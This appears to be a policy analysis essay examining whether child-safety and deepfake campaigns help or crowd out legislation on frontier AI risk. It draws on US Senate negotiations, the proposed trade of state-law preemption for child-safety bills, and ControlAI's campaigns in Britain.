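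The delay was short. On 30 July the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said that she and the majority leader, John Thune, would advance the bill on AI risks "immediately" after the recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). The senators were still drafting in mid-September and had published no text, so the committee might have had little to vote on in July. Still, a fixed date can force negotiators to finish, so losing it may have slowed them somewhat.

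Child safety may have delayed the bill by a few weeks, but it doesn't explain why the talks stalled in September. The senators disagreed about who would run the safety tests. According to another account, which Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* takes from Punchbowl, the problem was disagreements with Anthropic. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders against models.

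The child-safety push didn't stop other members of Congress from introducing frontier bills either. In the two weeks before the August markup, Mark Warner proposed testing frontier models before deployment, and Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the same period. But introducing a bill takes hardly any committee time. The attention of the few senators who can bring one to a vote is scarce, and Cruz was central to both child safety and frontier AI.

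Attention also shifted quickly from child safety to catastrophic risk. In September the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, gave the frontier bill new momentum. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. Child safety had taken priority for a few weeks, but these senators still did not think catastrophic risk could wait.

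### Does passing one AI law make a state feel finished?

In the states that have passed frontier laws, passing a popular chatbot law doesn't seem to have made legislators feel that they had dealt with AI. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and the state's first chatbot law two weeks later. In 2026 he signed two bills on AI evaluators and auditors on 9 September and Adam's Law, on children's chatbots, the next day. New York passed its first chatbot law in May 2025, its frontier law late that year and a much stricter chatbot law in 2026. Connecticut put chatbot rules and protection for frontier developers' employees in the same act.

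Different legislators can work on catastrophic risk and present harms at the same time, which probably helps. In California, Scott Wiener sponsored SB 53 and Steve Padilla led the work on chatbots. Governors may also find it convenient to sign several AI bills within a few weeks.

Most states with chatbot laws have no frontier law. This is only weak evidence that their legislators thought a chatbot law was enough, because few of these states had a serious frontier bill to take up. Stronger evidence would be legislators dropping a frontier bill after passing a chatbot law, and there is no clear example of that.

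California and New York have passed laws on both chatbots and frontier AI, but that doesn't prove that one kind of law helps the other. A state with many technology companies and an interest in regulating them might pass both anyway. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, raises a similar problem with claims that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. It argues for a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased both investment and worry. Rapid progress in AI could likewise increase the number of both chatbot and frontier bills, which would hide any competition between them.

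A weak federal law could close the subject more effectively than a feeling of satisfaction, if it also prevented the states from doing more.

### The offer to trade child safety for preemption

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a deal with Congress to preempt some state AI laws. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in exchange, the White House might support several measures that members of Congress wanted: the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people's voices and appearance, and age verification requirements. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the talks for the Senate.

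Supporters of preemption had already tried twice to get it through Congress, and child safety had come up in the bargaining both times.

| Date | What supporters of preemption proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | A five-year moratorium that would still let states protect children online and artists' likenesses | The Senate removed the moratorium, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defense bill, possibly merged with child-safety rules | Congressional leaders left it out |
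| June 2026 | White House support for child-safety and likeness bills in exchange for preemption | No endorsement from Trump by late July |

Blackburn negotiated the 2025 compromise with Cruz but withdrew her support a day later, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) attributes her withdrawal mainly to Tennessee's own AI laws and her long campaign for a federal law on children's online safety. The White House therefore had good reason to offer her that law a year later. Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026) reports that an unnamed conservative leader saw the package as the administration's last chance to win over some of the populists angry about AI.

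How much the trade would have weakened frontier-risk laws depends on which state laws it would have preempted. Blackburn's office ruled out "blanket" preemption and, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of "subject-matter" preemption, which usually means that a federal law displaces state laws only on the subjects it covers. If the package had covered only children, likenesses and age checks, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would probably have survived, but the White House would have gained little of the relief it wanted from state AI rules. White House staff disagreed about how broad the preemption should be, according to Axios.

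A broader version would have been a very bad deal for frontier safety. The three state laws would have lost their force, and none of the bills named in the reports would have replaced them. Children and performers would have gained federal protection, and the cost would have fallen on people worried about a different danger, who had no obvious seat in the negotiation. The talks also pushed a frontier measure aside, because they suggested that the broader draft from Obernolte and Trahan was unlikely to be the main AI bill of that Congress. (Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, gives Blackburn's package a three-year term, but probably confuses it with that draft.)

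The deal met opposition from several sides. Duball reports that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office on 20 July but didn't endorse the package. The next day Cruz said he intended to hold a markup if Blackburn introduced it (NAMIC (2026)). Free-speech advocates disliked the online safety bills themselves. In *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), the think tank ITIF called for Congress to handle the three issues separately.

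For frontier risk, the most important opponents of the trade were the people it was supposed to please. In February, 40 attorneys general endorsed the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and, in the same letter, rejected the House version, partly because of its "expansive preemption language" (NAAG (2026)). In March a coalition of parents, young people and campaign groups objected to the House package because each part of it would have overridden some state laws. Child-safety groups were also uncomfortable with the June offer, even though it included the stronger Senate bill that many of them wanted.

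The attorneys general and the parents were mainly protecting state laws on children, so their opposition was only a limited defence of frontier laws. A narrower offer that left the children's laws alone might have satisfied some of them. The 2025 moratorium tested this, since it would have exempted child-safety laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the compromise still did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn evidently came to doubt the exemption too. Child-safety groups may keep defending state AI laws in general partly because a broad rule on "AI" can easily cover a chatbot law by accident.

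So far, the popularity of child safety has helped frontier laws more than it has hurt them. It made child-safety bills valuable enough to offer in a trade, but it also gave parents enough influence to make the trade difficult. That could change if a president and Congress agreed on narrower terms.

### What ControlAI gained from campaigning on deepfakes

ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes is the best-known test of whether campaigning on present harms builds power for later action on catastrophic risk. From December 2023 to June 2024, the organisation sought to ban deepfakes "across the supply chain", by regulating the companies that build and supply the tools as well as the people who publish the images. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators publicly supported the proposal, including members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish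 Parliament. ControlAI also drafted bills for Britain and the United States and led a coalition of groups, most of which did not work on AI risk.

ControlAI changed course after publishing *A Narrow Path*, which proposes banning superintelligence for twenty years. In March 2025 it began the Direct Institutional Plan, in which its staff brief legislators in person about extinction risk and ask them to support binding rules.

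Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, thinks ControlAI should have started briefing lawmakers on extinction risk sooner. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that the group began with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise". The results of its earlier methods were unclear, and it was hard to tell how much ControlAI had contributed to them. Policy experts had warned that politicians weren't ready to hear about extinction, and some recommended working on current issues instead. Alfour says they were wrong. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

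Alfour's explanation is that most politicians have never heard the argument. Once somebody gets their attention and explains the risk, they need little persuading, because they don't want everyone to die either. If that is right, a group whose real concern is extinction would reach its goal more directly by explaining that risk than by campaigning on present harms.

ControlAI recruited lawmakers at almost the same rate in both campaigns, roughly nine a month, gaining 64 supporters in about seven months on deepfakes and 112 in about twelve months on superintelligence. This supports Alfour's claim that extinction is no harder to raise than deepfakes. It gives little support to the idea that the first campaign made the second easier, because recruitment should then have sped up. The comparison is rough, because ControlAI's staff and budget may have changed, and endorsing a specific ban is a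 bigger commitment for a politician than signing a general statement.

A better test would be to compare the names of the 64 supporters of the deepfake campaign with those of the 112 people who later signed the statement on superintelligence. If many names appear on both lists, the first campaign probably gave ControlAI useful contacts. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

### Do 112 supporters amount to influence?

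Several commenters on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* doubted that ControlAI's numbers meant much. One counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 lawmakers, about 5 percent of the chamber's 650 seats. The others sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter added that the Lords has limited power and debates five to ten subjects every working day. Alfour replied that the essay was meant to show that the experts' warnings were wrong, not to report ControlAI's full impact.

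The same critic looked up what five of the MPs had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, Grok's fake nudes or data centers' effect on the climate. Five MPs are a tiny sample, but they suggest that politicians who worry about present harms are often willing to sign a statement about extinction too. That counts against the idea that concern about present harms displaces concern about extinction, and somewhat in favour of the idea that the second can build on the first. But it also suggests that few of the signatories treat extinction as a priority.

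Another commenter distinguished signing a vague statement from passing a law that would cost companies a lot of money. Attention and information might be enough to get a signature, but passing the law would require persuading politicians. California's SB 1047 supports this, since it passed easily and the governor still vetoed it. ControlAI's 112 supporters haven't yet faced a comparable choice.

The director of a French group that does similar work was more positive, calling the result impressive, and another reader thought it made success seem much more likely. Alfour also had a reason to present the current campaign favourably, since he complains in the essay that it is hard to raise money for it.

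The United States provides better evidence that work on present harms builds power to act on frontier risk. Cruz and Klobuchar wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act together in 2024, and two years later they were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. Their earlier success may have made that partnership easier, though Cruz would have been in the talks anyway as committee chairman. For at least one child-safety group, concern about children did not crowd out concern about AI in general. The Heat Initiative signed the letter against preemption in March 2026 and is also one of the four nonprofits that sued on 12 November 2026 to halt the development of more advanced models.

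### Is it wrong to use one cause to advance another?

Parents have objected strongly to others using their cause to pass preemption. Their March letter to House leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), quotes an official of NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, acknowledging talk of "leveraging, or using, possibly, a kid's package" to do so. The signatories, some of whom had lost children, replied that they "did not ask for preemption. The companies did."

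This is the clearest kind of misuse, because it would use the families' cause against laws they support. They had spent years asking for a duty of care, but the House bill expressly said that it created none. The letter warned that platforms would cite that sentence in court against families who were already suing them.

ControlAI's case is less clear. One commenter accused it of exaggerating the danger of deepfakes and guessed that its real aim was to slow down AI. Alfour rejected the charge, pointed to the arguments in the campaign's policy report, and said that most people find non-consensual sexual deepfakes deeply immoral whatever they think about extinction. His remark about funding suggests that the group had more than one motive, but a campaigner can sincerely want to stop sexual deepfakes and also hope that the work will attract donors.

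Mixed motives become a problem mainly when the two aims conflict. Suppose a group that cares most about catastrophic risk helps parents with a chatbot bill because the bill requires independent audits. Late in the session, the companies offer to accept the audits if legislators drop the families' right to sue. The group would be tempted to take the deal, while the parents might care most about the right to sue. If the parents had known the group's priorities from the start, they could at least have decided how far to trust it.

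A group that hides its main concern also risks losing its allies when they find out, and opponents can then portray the child-safety campaign as a cover for slowing AI. Alfour, who defends the deepfake campaign, thinks it is wrong for people at policy organisations who believe in extinction risk not to say so clearly.

Open alliances do exist. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation work on both child safety and the risks of advanced AI, and both signed the parents' letter. They shared an interest with the parents because preemption could have overridden both chatbot laws and frontier laws. The groups could sign without pretending that the letter was about superintelligence or requiring the parents to take a position on superintelligence.

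Some critics of extinction warnings would reject even an open alliance. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 article by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, whose title urges people to focus on AI's real harms "over the end-of-humanity hype". These critics argue that extinction warnings serve technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products already do. An advocate who holds this view has good reason to refuse help from a frontier-risk group, even on a bill that both support. In the experiments, the warnings didn't consistently make people care less about present harms, which weakens one part of the argument. But the experiments can't show whose interests the warnings serve.
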